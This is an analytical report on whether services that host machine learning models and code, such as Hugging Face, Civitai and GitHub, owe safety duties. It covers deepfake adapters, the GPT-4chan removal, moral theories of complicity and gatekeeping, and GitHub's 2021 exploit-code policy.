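# Should tools that make machine learning easy to share carry safety responsibilities?

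## How sharing tools put machine learning in anyone's hands

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Building a good one takes specialists, costly hardware and a great deal of data, but a finished model can be copied like any other large file. Several online services have therefore grown up where people publish models for others to find, alter and run. The best known is Hugging Face, a general library of models and datasets. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, holds mostly program code but also some models, and Civitai specialises in models that generate images. In this report, these services are all called *hosts*, meaning services that store, list or run models, code or datasets made by other people.

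Some users do harm with what they find, for instance by making sexual images of real people without their consent. Whether the host owes those people anything is disputed in both ethics and law, and nobody can answer the question without knowing what hosts do.

### Weights and adapters

The file that people download from a host usually contains *model weights*, the millions or billions of numbers a model learned in training. A computer produces an answer or a picture by combining the user's input with these numbers through layers of arithmetic, and it needs nothing more from the developer. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. With a closed model, people send their requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter the requests or suspend an account. The developer loses that control once someone has downloaded the weights.

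Someone who has a model's weights can also *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a specific purpose. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the example of training an image model on pictures of cows to make it better at depicting livestock.

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so people usually use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If one layer of the model is a grid of numbers W, with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with W + BA and trains only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the layer holds about 16.8 million numbers and the correction about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. A file of such corrections is called an *adapter*. It is small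 and works only with the base model, but it can add a drawing style or one person's face.

### From developer to user

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a supply chain. Developers release model weights, and hosts distribute them. Modifiers download the weights, fine-tune them and upload the result, sometimes over several rounds. Other people build applications for users, such as a website with an upload button. Users with some skill can skip the application and download the weights directly from the host.

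Everyone who helps build or share a model removes some *friction*, meaning the skill, time, money and searching a person needs to use a capability. Take making convincing new pictures of a particular person. The developer pays to train an image model, which hardly any individual could afford. The host makes the model easy to find. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, quote a textbook by Hugging Face researchers on the early days, when pretrained models "were just posted anywhere" and users of one programming framework would find only models for the other.

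Hawkins and colleagues report that an adapter that reproduces someone's likeness can be trained with as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. The researchers trained no adapters themselves. They took these figures from uploaders' descriptions, guidance on Civitai and a YouTube tutorial, and tutorials tend to understate the work involved. Some of the most popular adapters used around 200 images, and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory requires an expensive gaming card, which an ordinary laptop doesn't have. But even if training took ten times as long as claimed, a hobbyist could do it in an afternoon.

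People also don't need their own graphics card to train an adapter. Civitai lets them do it on its site, and Kamachee and colleagues cite the company's figure of 446,000 adapters for 2024.

Once an adapter is online, other people can use it without any photographs. They still need to download it with the base model, have a computer that can run both, and be patient enough to install the software. A *hosted demo* is a web page that runs a model on the host's or the uploader's computers, so a visitor needs only a browser. Hugging Face calls these pages Spaces.

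### How involved a host can be

Hosts differ a good deal in how much of this work they do. From least to most involved, a host can:

1. Store the file. The host keeps a copy and sends it to whoever asks. When Gorwa and Veale compared the main services in November 2023, GitHub was close to this end: visitors could download models there but could not try them out on the site.
2. Rank and recommend it. Hugging Face computes a "trending score" for each model and uses it to order the models on its website, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg note in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). A visitor who came for nothing in particular leaves with what the ranking put on top.
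3. Run it. The host supplies the computer as well as the file. Besides Spaces, Hugging Face has sold a service that puts a model online "in minutes" and another that trains one from an uploaded dataset without any coding.
4. Take payment for it. Hugging Face charges by the hour for the hardware behind Spaces. Algorithmia, an earlier marketplace that opened in 2013, took a fee each time someone queried a model. Civitai sells a credit called Buzz, at $5 for 5,000, which users can pass on to uploaders as tips.

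Tips for shared models can be tiny. Hawkins and colleagues added up the tips on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" and got roughly $1,500. Payment still changes the host's incentive, because the host now earns more as use grows.

The scale measures what the host does, not how dangerous a model is. If anything, a host that does more has more control over how the model is used. A host that only stores a file cannot track it once someone downloads it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. A host that runs the model handles every request, so it can filter requests, keep records or switch the model off.

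One company can also play different roles for different files. In 2022 the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had fine-tuned it on over 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. Anyone could download it with a click or try it in the browser. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, stepped in after three days and offered to let the model stay if Kilcher added more warnings and turned off the browser version and one-click deployment. Hugging Face would then store the model but no longer run it. Its staff eventually rejected this compromise and blocked access completely.

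### From Gradio to Stable Diffusion

Programmers shared code by email and on bulletin boards long before it became a business. SourceForge began offering free hosting to open-source projects in 1999, and GitHub followed in 2008. Hugging Face started in 2016 as a chatbot company, and by 2019 it was distributing language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The service it built to do this has since become the world's main place to share open-weight models, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

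Sharing a file still left out everybody who couldn't program. In *Gradio*, Abid, Abdalla and colleagues (2019) presented a programming library that turns a model into a web page. They had interviewed 12 machine learning researchers who worked with specialists from other fields, and the researchers wanted to send a colleague a link, ideally without uploading the model to a server. With Gradio, the model stays on the researcher's machine, and an encrypted connection carries the visitor's input there and brings the result back. The visitor can use the model from a phone. Setup took about ten minutes in the pilot study.

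Until late 2022, most of the traffic on Hugging Face was for research models that classify text or turn it into numbers that other programs can compare. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Image generation arrived that year. In April, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced near-photographic pictures from a short description, but OpenAI did not release the weights. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model with open weights. DreamBooth, a technique for adding a particular person to such a model from three to five pictures, followed in September, and Civitai opened in November.

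Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, found in its internal download logs that models of Stable Diffusion's type rose from under 1 per cent of all downloads to 20 per cent in a year. They also found a new layer of intermediaries. Some fine-tune other people's models or make artistic adapters for them. Others *quantize* them, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantizing matters more as models grow, and the average downloaded model was 17 times as large in 2025 as in 2020.

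Chains of models built from other models can get long. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models, including an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. The IBM model had 18 direct offspring: 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes. Just two of those fine-tunes gave rise to all the later descendants. IBM may never have heard of most of the people who made these descendants, and a person who downloads a fifth-generation file is relying on the work of several strangers.

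### Hugging Face in 2026

Hugging Face held about 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia, the chipmaker he heads, had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. By his count, which is the latest, Hugging Face had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 18 million people and more than 200,000 companies used it.

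Longpre and colleagues found that more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, and that together these models accounted for only 2.4 per cent of all downloads.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. As of 4 December, Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department may be one obstacle. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that the department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a main channel for distributing AI, and whether Nvidia could then use it against competitors. The department's concern is competition, but people who worry about misuse start from the same fact, which is that so many models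 pass through Hugging Face that its rules reach a large share of those who use open models. Gorwa and Veale called it a potential "chokepoint" in 2023. Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's chips. He also says Nvidia can help improve safety, among other things, but gives no details.

### What easy sharing was for

The people who built these tools were trying to solve real problems, and to a fair extent they did. The plainest benefit is reuse. Huang argues that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced systems without training each one from scratch. Nvidia sells the hardware that such models run on, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but the family trees on Hugging Face show reuse on a very large scale. Some of it serves safety directly. The most downloaded model in the snapshot that Laufer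 and colleagues took was a detector of explicit images, which they suggest websites may use for content moderation. (Raw download counts need some caution, because automatic software fetches certain models over and over.)

Gradio was meant to let people who understand a problem test models built to solve it. In its pilot study, Abid and colleagues observed a machine learning researcher and a cardiologist who had together developed a model for spotting pacemakers in ultrasound images. Until then the cardiologist had handed over videos in monthly batches and received accuracy figures in return, but he had never been able to try the model himself. He opened the link and put in an image of his own with a pacemaker clearly visible, which the model identified. When he painted over the pacemaker and resubmitted the image, the model answered "no pacemaker", and both he and the researcher were audibly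 relieved. He then tried to make the model fail. It handled most of the harder images but often went wrong when he mirrored one left to right, and he flagged those errors so that the images went to the researcher's computer for analysis. The study covered only one pair of users over a short time, but the cardiologist was able to find a fault that the monthly accuracy figures had not revealed, without writing any code.

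## The argument that making misuse easy creates a duty

A link let a cardiologist test a model without writing code, and the same kind of link would just as easily let someone make a fake nude image of a classmate from a photograph. Many people conclude that a company that makes misuse this easy takes on a duty to do something about it. The argument for that conclusion has several steps, and people who argue about it often have different duties in mind or mean different things by "responsible".

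### Cause, blame, liability and duty

Suppose someone downloads an adapter of a real woman's face from a website, makes sexual pictures of her and posts them online. The site helped to *cause* the harm because it supplied a file the abuser used. It is *blameworthy* only if its staff had a choice and knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to. It is *legally liable* if a court or regulator can punish it or make it pay, which varies by country. It has a *duty to prevent* such harm if it ought to act before the next person downloads the file.

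Contributing to harm, being to blame for it, being liable for it and having a duty to prevent it often occur separately. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the two philosophers' book, Joseph Reagle gives the example of a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm. She contributes to the harm people later do with it, but she may be blameless. A company can also be liable without having committed the crime in question. British regulators fined the bank HSBC $85 million for poor monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing, a case that Huang discusses in a University of Chicago dissertation. A passer-by who sees a child drowning has a duty to help even if they did not cause the danger.

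Duties also differ in weight. The philosopher Christian Barry, in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), measures this in two ways. One is how far people can excuse themselves by pointing to what compliance would cost them, or to the good they would do by not complying. The other is how much they must spend on putting things right if they fail. Five duties come up in arguments about hosts, roughly from lightest to heaviest:

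| Duty | What the host does | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove on notice | Takes down a file after a sound complaint | Uploaders whom someone wrongly reports |
| Enforce its own rules | Acts against files that break its published policy, even if nobody complains | Uploaders whose work falls into a banned category |
| Screen uploads | Checks files or their descriptions around the time of publication | All uploaders, through delays and false alarms |
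| Gate access | Makes users identify themselves, accept terms or win approval | Everyone who wants the file |
| Design against misuse | Changes or leaves out features that abusers could exploit | Everyone who would have used the feature |

The order is rough, because each duty comes in mild and severe versions. When Meta released its Llama 2 models through Hugging Face, only people on a list of approved email addresses could download them. Other gated models only ask for contact details. Nobody verified those details when Gorwa and Veale looked, and they suggest that asking for them may be "friction theatre". Hugging Face first proposed a design measure for GPT-4chan, which was to turn off the browser version.

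Screening is also hard to reconcile with removal on notice. Many laws protect a host from liability for content it does not know about, and a host that screens content may lose that protection for what it finds. Keller (2020), in *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability*, observes that policymakers want platforms to proactively find and remove illegal content and also want to keep the existing immunities. Keller thinks these aims are much harder to combine than they look.

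### The argument in four premises

The case for a duty runs as follows:

1. Easier access adds harm. Some people misuse a capability who would not have done so if it had stayed hard to get.
2. The host's contribution to this harm is of a kind that grounds a duty.
3. The host can reduce the harm at a cost it can bear.
4. Nobody else is clearly better placed to reduce it.

If all four are true of some kind of file, the host ought to take the measures it can reasonably take. Anyone who uses the argument has to make it separately for each kind of file and each measure, since an adapter trained on a private person's face and a model that counts cars raise different problems.

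Premises 1 and 3 are empirical. The added harm depends on how many blocked users would get the same thing elsewhere, and the burden depends on what a host can detect. Premises 2 and 4 concern morality and the division of labour, so thinking about cases is more useful for assessing them.

A host could have a duty even if premise 2 were false, just as the passer-by does. But people can usually decline a rescue that would require a great sacrifice, and they have less justification for declining when they helped create the danger. Premise 2 therefore affects how much a host must be willing to sacrifice.

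### Removing an obstacle

Moral philosophers have traditionally distinguished doing harm from allowing it, and most people think doing harm is harder to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if there were no moral difference between the two, there ought to be an outcry at our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

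A host that makes misuse easier removes an obstacle to harm, and philosophers disagree about whether removing an obstacle counts as doing harm or allowing it. Philippa Foot distinguished between starting a harmful sequence of events and letting an existing one continue. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard 2024) explains that Foot counted removing an obstacle as merely allowing harm, even though it takes an action. Others, including Jonathan Bennett and Warren Quinn, put more weight on the action and would call it doing harm.

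In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland propose enabling harm as a third category alongside doing and allowing harm. Their examples all involve a cart on a hill and a man called Tom at the bottom. If John pushes the cart into Tom, he does harm, because his action explains the injury and an unbroken causal process runs from the push to Tom. If the cart is already rolling and John fails to put a rock in its way, he allows harm. If John removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, he enables harm, because his action helps to explain the injury but did not start the process that caused it.

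They then tested the distinction on American online workers, with 30 people reading each version of each story. In one experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom. When John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have acted otherwise, the average was 6.2 for pushing the cart, 5.9 for removing the rock and 4.3 for failing to place one. When John could not have known about Tom, the averages were 4.9, 2.5 and 2.6. So people judged enabling harm much like doing it when John knew Tom would be hurt, and much like failing to prevent it when he could not have known.

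The labels were less clear-cut than the ratings. When another group had to label the story in which John knowingly removes the rock, 37 per cent chose enabling, 33 per cent doing and 30 per cent allowing. A survey also can't establish what anyone owes. Still, the ratings suggest that hosts and their critics can agree that knowledge matters without first agreeing on what to call the removal of friction.

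The cart case differs from hosting a model in three ways. Once the rock is gone, nobody has to decide to run Tom over, whereas an abuser has to choose to misuse the model. John knows that Tom in particular will be hurt, but a host usually knows only that some of its users will hurt someone. Removing the rock helps nobody, while easy access to models helps many people.

### Contributing to someone else's wrong

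Work on complicity deals directly with cases where a second person chooses to do wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) set out to distinguish the many ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing. In a short account of the book, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, to cause a wrong that somebody else commits. This is more than associating with wrongdoers but less than planning and carrying out the wrong with them.

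Reagle sets out their view of blame as a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the act was wrong. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is the size of the contribution, and S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows how they combine. A host that doesn't want anyone to be abused has an S of zero, which leaves R × B × C. That can still be large, so good intentions are not a full defence. Because R multiplies everything else, a host with no way of knowing what a file is for is blameless however bad the result. Its share of blame rises as soon as someone tells it.

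The size of the contribution, C, depends partly on whether the wrong could have happened without it. A host with the only copy of an adapter makes an essential contribution. If there are 20 copies elsewhere, Lepora and Goodin would call the contribution potentially essential, since abusers need this host on some routes to the harm but not on others. C also depends on how close the contribution comes to the harm and whether the contributor can take it back. Hosts can't easily take back a file once they have published it, which is a reason to check risky files first.

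Lepora and Goodin were thinking mainly of humanitarian work, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed starving people. They accept that this can be the right choice, but insist the agency is still contributing to a wrong and should admit it. A host might likewise be right to keep a useful model online and still owe something to the people others use it to hurt.

### From the library to the shop

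A host that stores a general-purpose image model is in much the same position as a library that lends a chemistry book to a reader who later poisons someone. The librarian knew nothing of the plan, the book has taught thousands of students, and the poisoner still had to find the ingredients and do the work. Few people would blame the library, and questioning every borrower would put off many honest readers.

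If a locksmith teaches an evening class on opening locks and a pupil turns to burglary, the locksmith has contributed more than a library that lent the pupil a book, because the class taught a skill that the book might not have. Like the library, though, the locksmith didn't know what the pupil would do. Perhaps locksmiths should record their pupils' names, but it still seems wrong to blame one for an honest class that most pupils put to honest use. One-click training and ready-made adapters resemble the class because they replace skill that users would otherwise need. But the locksmith has perhaps 15 pupils and can look them over, while Hugging Face has millions of users, so some misuse is practically certain. The staff can't tell from this which file to remove, but they can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen a problem. They therefore have a duty to look for misuse, at least where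 looking takes little effort.

In the next case, a customer in a hardware shop asks for bolt cutters and mentions that he needs them to get into his ex-wife's house. Bolt cutters are ordinary tools, and he could buy a pair elsewhere, but selling them to him is still plainly wrong. The shop contributes no more than the locksmith did, and arguably less, so the difference must be that the shop knows what he wants them for.

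Online hosts can also learn what a user plans to do. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines Civitai's bounty system, which lets users post paid requests for specific kinds of AI-generated media. A customer who requests explicit pictures of a named woman has stated the plan in writing. A post that no employee has read is not quite the same as a remark made to a shopkeeper, but Civitai designed the form and can search the text, so it could not easily excuse itself by saying that nobody had looked.

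Finally, suppose the shop sends an employee to cut the lock for the customer. If the shop knows the plan, it is more than complicit; it is a partner. Reagle says much the same of consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. Even if the customer has kept quiet about the plan, the employee at the door can ask whose house it is. A hosted demo falls in between. Usually no employee is watching, so the host has not adopted anyone's plan, but it can still check requests and refuse them.

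Premise 2 therefore holds, but the duty varies in strength. Making misuse easy, without any further knowledge, creates only light duties, such as taking complaints and running simple checks. A host that receives a specific warning about a file must remove it, even if it only stores the file. A host that runs a model is also responsible for misuse it could have noticed.

### Who is best placed to act

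The most useful work on premise 4 comes from law and economics. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. He called this *gatekeeper liability* when a private party can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Boatright (2007), in *Reluctant Guardians*, lists accountants, bankers, bartenders, gun dealers and internet providers among the examples.

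The usual reason for recruiting gatekeepers is cost. As Huang explains, police forces have limited budgets, and heavier penalties do little to deter offenders who cannot pay them. Someone who deals with the offender directly may notice the misconduct sooner and stop it at lower cost. Two of the conditions Huang takes from Kraakman are that the gatekeeper can intervene effectively and can do so more cheaply than the state.

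Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, made a similar but more general argument that the burden of preventing a harm should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent it for the least money or effort. Suppose that a host needs one hour of staff time to remove an adapter that people would have used to make 50 abusive pictures, while a victim's lawyer needs ten hours to get a single picture taken down. The host spends about a minute per picture prevented. If 80 per cent of the blocked users find the adapter elsewhere, removing it prevents only ten pictures, and the host spends six minutes on each, still a hundredth of the lawyer's time. These figures are invented, but they show that nearly all the blocked users would have to find the adapter elsewhere before the host became a poor choice.

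The abuser could prevent the harm simply by not causing it, but abusers are often anonymous or live abroad. A developer, unlike a host, can choose what goes into the training data, but can do little after release. The company that builds an application sees what its customers do with it. Whoever installs a vision model in a surveillance system knows where the cameras point, while the host may never find out. The host is best placed to prevent harm when a file's purpose is clear from its page and many people download it from the same place.

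Gorwa and Veale see hosts in roughly this role. They call them a "regulatory access point", a place where rules can influence a scattered chain of developers, modifiers and users. Their main worry is whether hosts have the means to do this carefully, fairly and proportionately, since most are small next to the big social networks, and judging a model can take real scientific work. They don't think hosts should try to analyse every model for every harm. One of their proposals is a standard "evidence pack", which would tell complainants what they need to supply to show that a model can do harm or that someone has misused it off the site. Outside experts would then do part of the work.

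Abusers can also bypass a gatekeeper. Meta gave its original LLaMA model only to researchers, but people soon put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Gorwa and Veale also describe Shoggoth, a marketplace designed so that nobody could moderate it.

Gatekeepers can also check too much. Huang points out that when several gatekeepers compete, each has a reason to be a little stricter than the others, because wrongdoers will move to whoever checks least. Some banks have left Caribbean countries rather than risk serving money launderers, and people there who had done nothing wrong found it harder to get an account. A host that feared liability might likewise drop whole categories of research.

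Huang's analysis assumes that checks burden wrongdoers more than honest customers. This may not hold for gated models. A student with a passing interest may give up at an approval form that a determined harasser fills in under a false name. A host should have some reason to think that a gate will mainly stop people who would misuse the model before putting one up.

So premise 4 is fairly strong for removing a reported file, because only the host controls the page, but much weaker for how people use a general-purpose model after downloading it.

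### Objections

One objection is that the user chooses to do wrong, so responsibility ends with the person who made the pictures. Nothing on the host's site forced anyone to make them. But every case of complicity involves somebody else's free choice, including the sale of the bolt cutters. Barry's example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which then uses them to terrorise its people. He regards knowingly giving others the means to do harm as a particularly bad way of contributing to it. Because the choice was the user's, the user deserves most of the blame, and a host should not treat all its users as suspects. That counts against heavy gating, but hardly against removing a file after a complaint.

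Some defenders of hosts add that the abuser would have found the file somewhere else. Barry answers this too, with a case in which ten people separately dump waste into a river and kill Sally, who lives downstream, though the waste of any five would have been enough. None of the ten made a difference, but we would scoff at any of them who offered that as an excuse. The reply works for blame and compensation, but less well for a duty to prevent harm. If every blocked user really does get the file elsewhere, removing it spares nobody, so the argument needs premise 1.

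*The host is neutral.* When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, an anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended this view of tools in general, under the slogan that guns don't kill, people do. He argues that if an object contained values, we should be able to find them by examining it, but all we find in a bridge is brick and stone.

Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that we can find the values in an object by asking why it has its features. Some city benches, for example, have high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. Miller proposes that an object embodies a value if it needs certain features to serve a value-laden function and those features have no other reasonable justification. By this standard, a model trained only to remove the clothes from photographs of women is not neutral, but a general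 image model may well be. The judgment depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, since an inventive uploader can find an innocent use for almost anything.

But even if Pitt is right that tools are neutral, that does little to excuse hosts. Bolt cutters are as neutral as a tool can be, and it was still wrong to sell them to that customer. Many hosts also rank models, run them and charge for computing time, so they are more than conduits. Librarians practise a better kind of neutrality when they don't ask readers why they want a book. A host can treat political opinions and unpopular research the same way and still act on a complaint from someone whose face an adapter reproduces.

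The hardest objection to answer is that private companies should not decide what research is allowed. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, warns that making firms enforce public rules can create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority" if governments design the system badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, makes a related point about hosting in general. Its *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) argues that the threat of liability or of gatekeeping duties makes intermediaries less willing to host other people's material.

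Critics can already point to Hugging Face's removal of satirical singing models of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, which it justified by citing the licence of the voice software behind them. Gorwa and Veale treat the removal as political intervention under outside pressure. Hugging Face's senior staff had debated GPT-4chan publicly on that model's discussion page, but Gorwa and Veale found no public discussion of the Xi models, whose pages and comments had disappeared.

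Defenders of a duty can answer that hosts hold this power anyway. A company that decides which models appear on its front page influences what people work on, and it could have deleted the Xi models with no safety duty at all. A duty can add a published reason for such decisions and a way to contest them. Gorwa and Veale want independent structures for appeals and oversight, and they point to GitHub, which complied with pressure to take down projects it considered legitimate but also helped the public become better able to fight such removals. This is a fair answer for narrow rules, such as a ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, where an outsider can check whether the host applied the rule correctly. It is less convincing when a host has to decide who counts as a genuine researcher. With GPT-4chan, Hugging Face's staff could not find a licence or gate that would restrict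 the model to research.

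## Dual use: the rules for hosting exploit code

Long before people uploaded models in large numbers, GitHub had to decide how to treat research that anyone can misuse, because security researchers and criminals want the same programs. An *exploit* is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, for example to get into an email server without a password. Researchers often publish a simple version, called a *proof of concept*, to show that a flaw is real. Exploits are *dual use* because the same file serves legitimate and harmful ends, and nothing in it shows what the next person intends to do with it.

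### Why defenders want working exploits in public

The most direct way for a company to find out whether somebody could break into its email server is to try. Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools, lets testers do this for many known flaws. Criminals use it too, as Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) points out.

Exploit code also helps people detect attacks. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) explains that researchers can use an exploit's source code to build tools that detect and block malicious software. These tools need something specific to look for, such as an unusual request that the exploit sends to a server. Someone with only a written warning about the flaw must guess what that request looks like.

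The third benefit is pressure to install patches. Software companies release patches to fix flaws, but many customers put off installing them. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can be the incentive they need, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Other analysts replied that some small organisations don't have the staff or money to patch quickly.

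Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary suggested a compromise in which researchers study an exploit privately and publish only advice on defending against it. Other people would still get some help detecting attacks, but they would have to take the advice on trust and could not test their own servers. Tavis Ormandy, a vulnerability researcher at Google, saw no way to share such tools with professionals while keeping them from attackers, but he thought the benefits of sharing were worth the risk.

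### The Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The flaws became known as ProxyLogon. Microsoft released patches, and more hacking groups began exploiting the flaws. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* relayed estimates that hackers had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. A week after the announcement, the security firm Palo Alto Networks estimated that 125,000 servers still lacked the patch.

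The next day Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the four flaws. He had worked out how to attack them by studying Microsoft's patches. GitHub disabled the code after six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). It explained that it had received reports of code for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Its rules at the time banned "active malware or exploits".

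Jang's code did not run as posted. He said it would crash with many errors, "Just for trolling the reader" (Malwarebytes, *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack a mole*, 2021). Three researchers found that it worked after some adjustments. Jang had in effect added his own friction, since a beginner probably could not make those repairs. He told Vice he had wanted to warn server owners while they still had time to patch. He also said it was fine for GitHub to take the code down.

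Other researchers minded much more than he did. Microsoft owned both the faulty product and GitHub, which had removed the attack code. Dave Kennedy, the founder of the security firm TrustedSec, wrote that he was "completely speechless" that Microsoft would remove a researcher's code against its own product after the patch was out. Some critics said GitHub left up similar exploits for other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, answered that he had seen GitHub remove those too, and he doubted that Microsoft had played any part. He called it reckless and stupid to publish a complete attack while, by his count, more than 50,000 servers were unpatched.

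Accounts of who made the decision differ. The Record reported that Microsoft's security team intervened, while GitHub said it acted on reports. Both could be true if the reports came from Microsoft. Even if GitHub had good reasons, outsiders couldn't check them. A host that removes an attack on its owner's product needs to show that it would also have removed an attack on a competitor's.

After the removal, copies of the code stayed on archive sites, and GitHub later allowed Jang and others to post it again. In *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, the security company Tenable objected that defenders had lost access while attackers shared the code on underground forums. But if the code was easy to find elsewhere, many defenders could find it too. A defender at a cautious company may still be less willing than a criminal to search strange websites.

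### The April draft

GitHub responded with a new draft of its rules. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, GitHub's chief security officer, Hanley (2021), wrote that the company wanted to separate "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research". The draft banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". It also let GitHub restrict research exploits for known flaws if they still posed a risk, GitHub was receiving reports of abuse, and the software's maintainers were working on a fix.

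The draft was narrower than the old rule, which could be read as banning Metasploit outright. But GitHub had not been enforcing the old rule, as one participant noted in the public discussion that vollmera (2021) opened on GitHub's behalf. After the Exchange affair, people expected GitHub to enforce the new one.

Jason Lang, a consultant at TrustedSec, objected to the word "harm", telling GitHub that one person might apply it to a single proof of concept and another to the whole of Metasploit. Someone else in the discussion said a simple attack kit might ruin a coffee shop that takes orders online but barely affect a bank, which leaves it unclear whose harm GitHub would count.

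Robert Graham of Errata Security found a more serious fault in the draft, SecurityWeek reported. Attackers had already set up their programs to download his code automatically, so he was technically breaking the rules even though he had only published it. A rule about how people use a file can therefore punish its author for what strangers do. Another participant warned that a hacking group could exploit this deliberately by using a popular defensive tool in its attacks until GitHub took the tool down, then carrying on with a private version.

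Some people disliked a request that developers of risky projects name a security contact. A person who publishes an exploit to expose a company's negligence may want to stay anonymous, especially since some countries' criminal laws on hacking tools leave researchers unsure what is legal. Others doubted that removing exploit code worked at all. One asked GitHub for statistics showing that removal curbs attacks already under way, but the discussion contains none.

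A few participants offered alternatives. One proposed that GitHub host only a basic proof of concept for the first 30 days after a patch, and allow ready-to-run versions and versions built to evade antivirus software only after that. This would have given slow organisations a month to install the patch while letting specialists study the flaw at once. Another participant, who described himself as a Microsoft shareholder, suggested that GitHub slow down downloads of code that live malware was fetching, or ask people to log in first.

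Hanley replied within days that the draft had failed to convey what GitHub meant. He wrote that GitHub did not "intend or want to adjudicate intent" and that it was requesting a contact, not requiring one. After two rounds of changes, several critics said they were satisfied. Tenable welcomed the revisions but still wanted GitHub to drop every provision for restricting dual-use material.

### The rule GitHub adopted

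GitHub put the new rule into force on 4 June 2021 and described the changes in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*. The wording in force in July 2026 keeps its main terms:

- GitHub allows dual-use content and supports posting material for research into flaws, malware or exploits. It assumes that people do so with good intentions.
- Nobody may use GitHub "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". Technical harms are overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops responding) and data loss. The ban covers cases with "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring".
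- In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict one particular copy of a dual-use file to disrupt an attack that is using GitHub to deliver it. Usually this means that people must log in to see the file. Removal is a last resort, restrictions are temporary where feasible, and the owner can appeal.
- GitHub recommends that authors label harmful content and give a contact for complaints, but does not require either.

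GitHub thus considers mainly whether someone is using its service in an attack now, and gives little weight to what the code could do. This policy spares GitHub from guessing what its users intend, which Hanley had said it did not want to do, but it also means that GitHub usually acts only after an attack has begun.

The list of harms doesn't clearly cover spying. A spy who copies a company's email without disrupting its systems causes no downtime and destroys nothing. Security professionals often count theft as "data loss", and GitHub may well do the same, but it doesn't state this in the text. A separate clause of GitHub's general policy forbids people to use its servers to gain unauthorised access to any device or account. That would cover some spies, but not those who download a tool and use it from their own computers.

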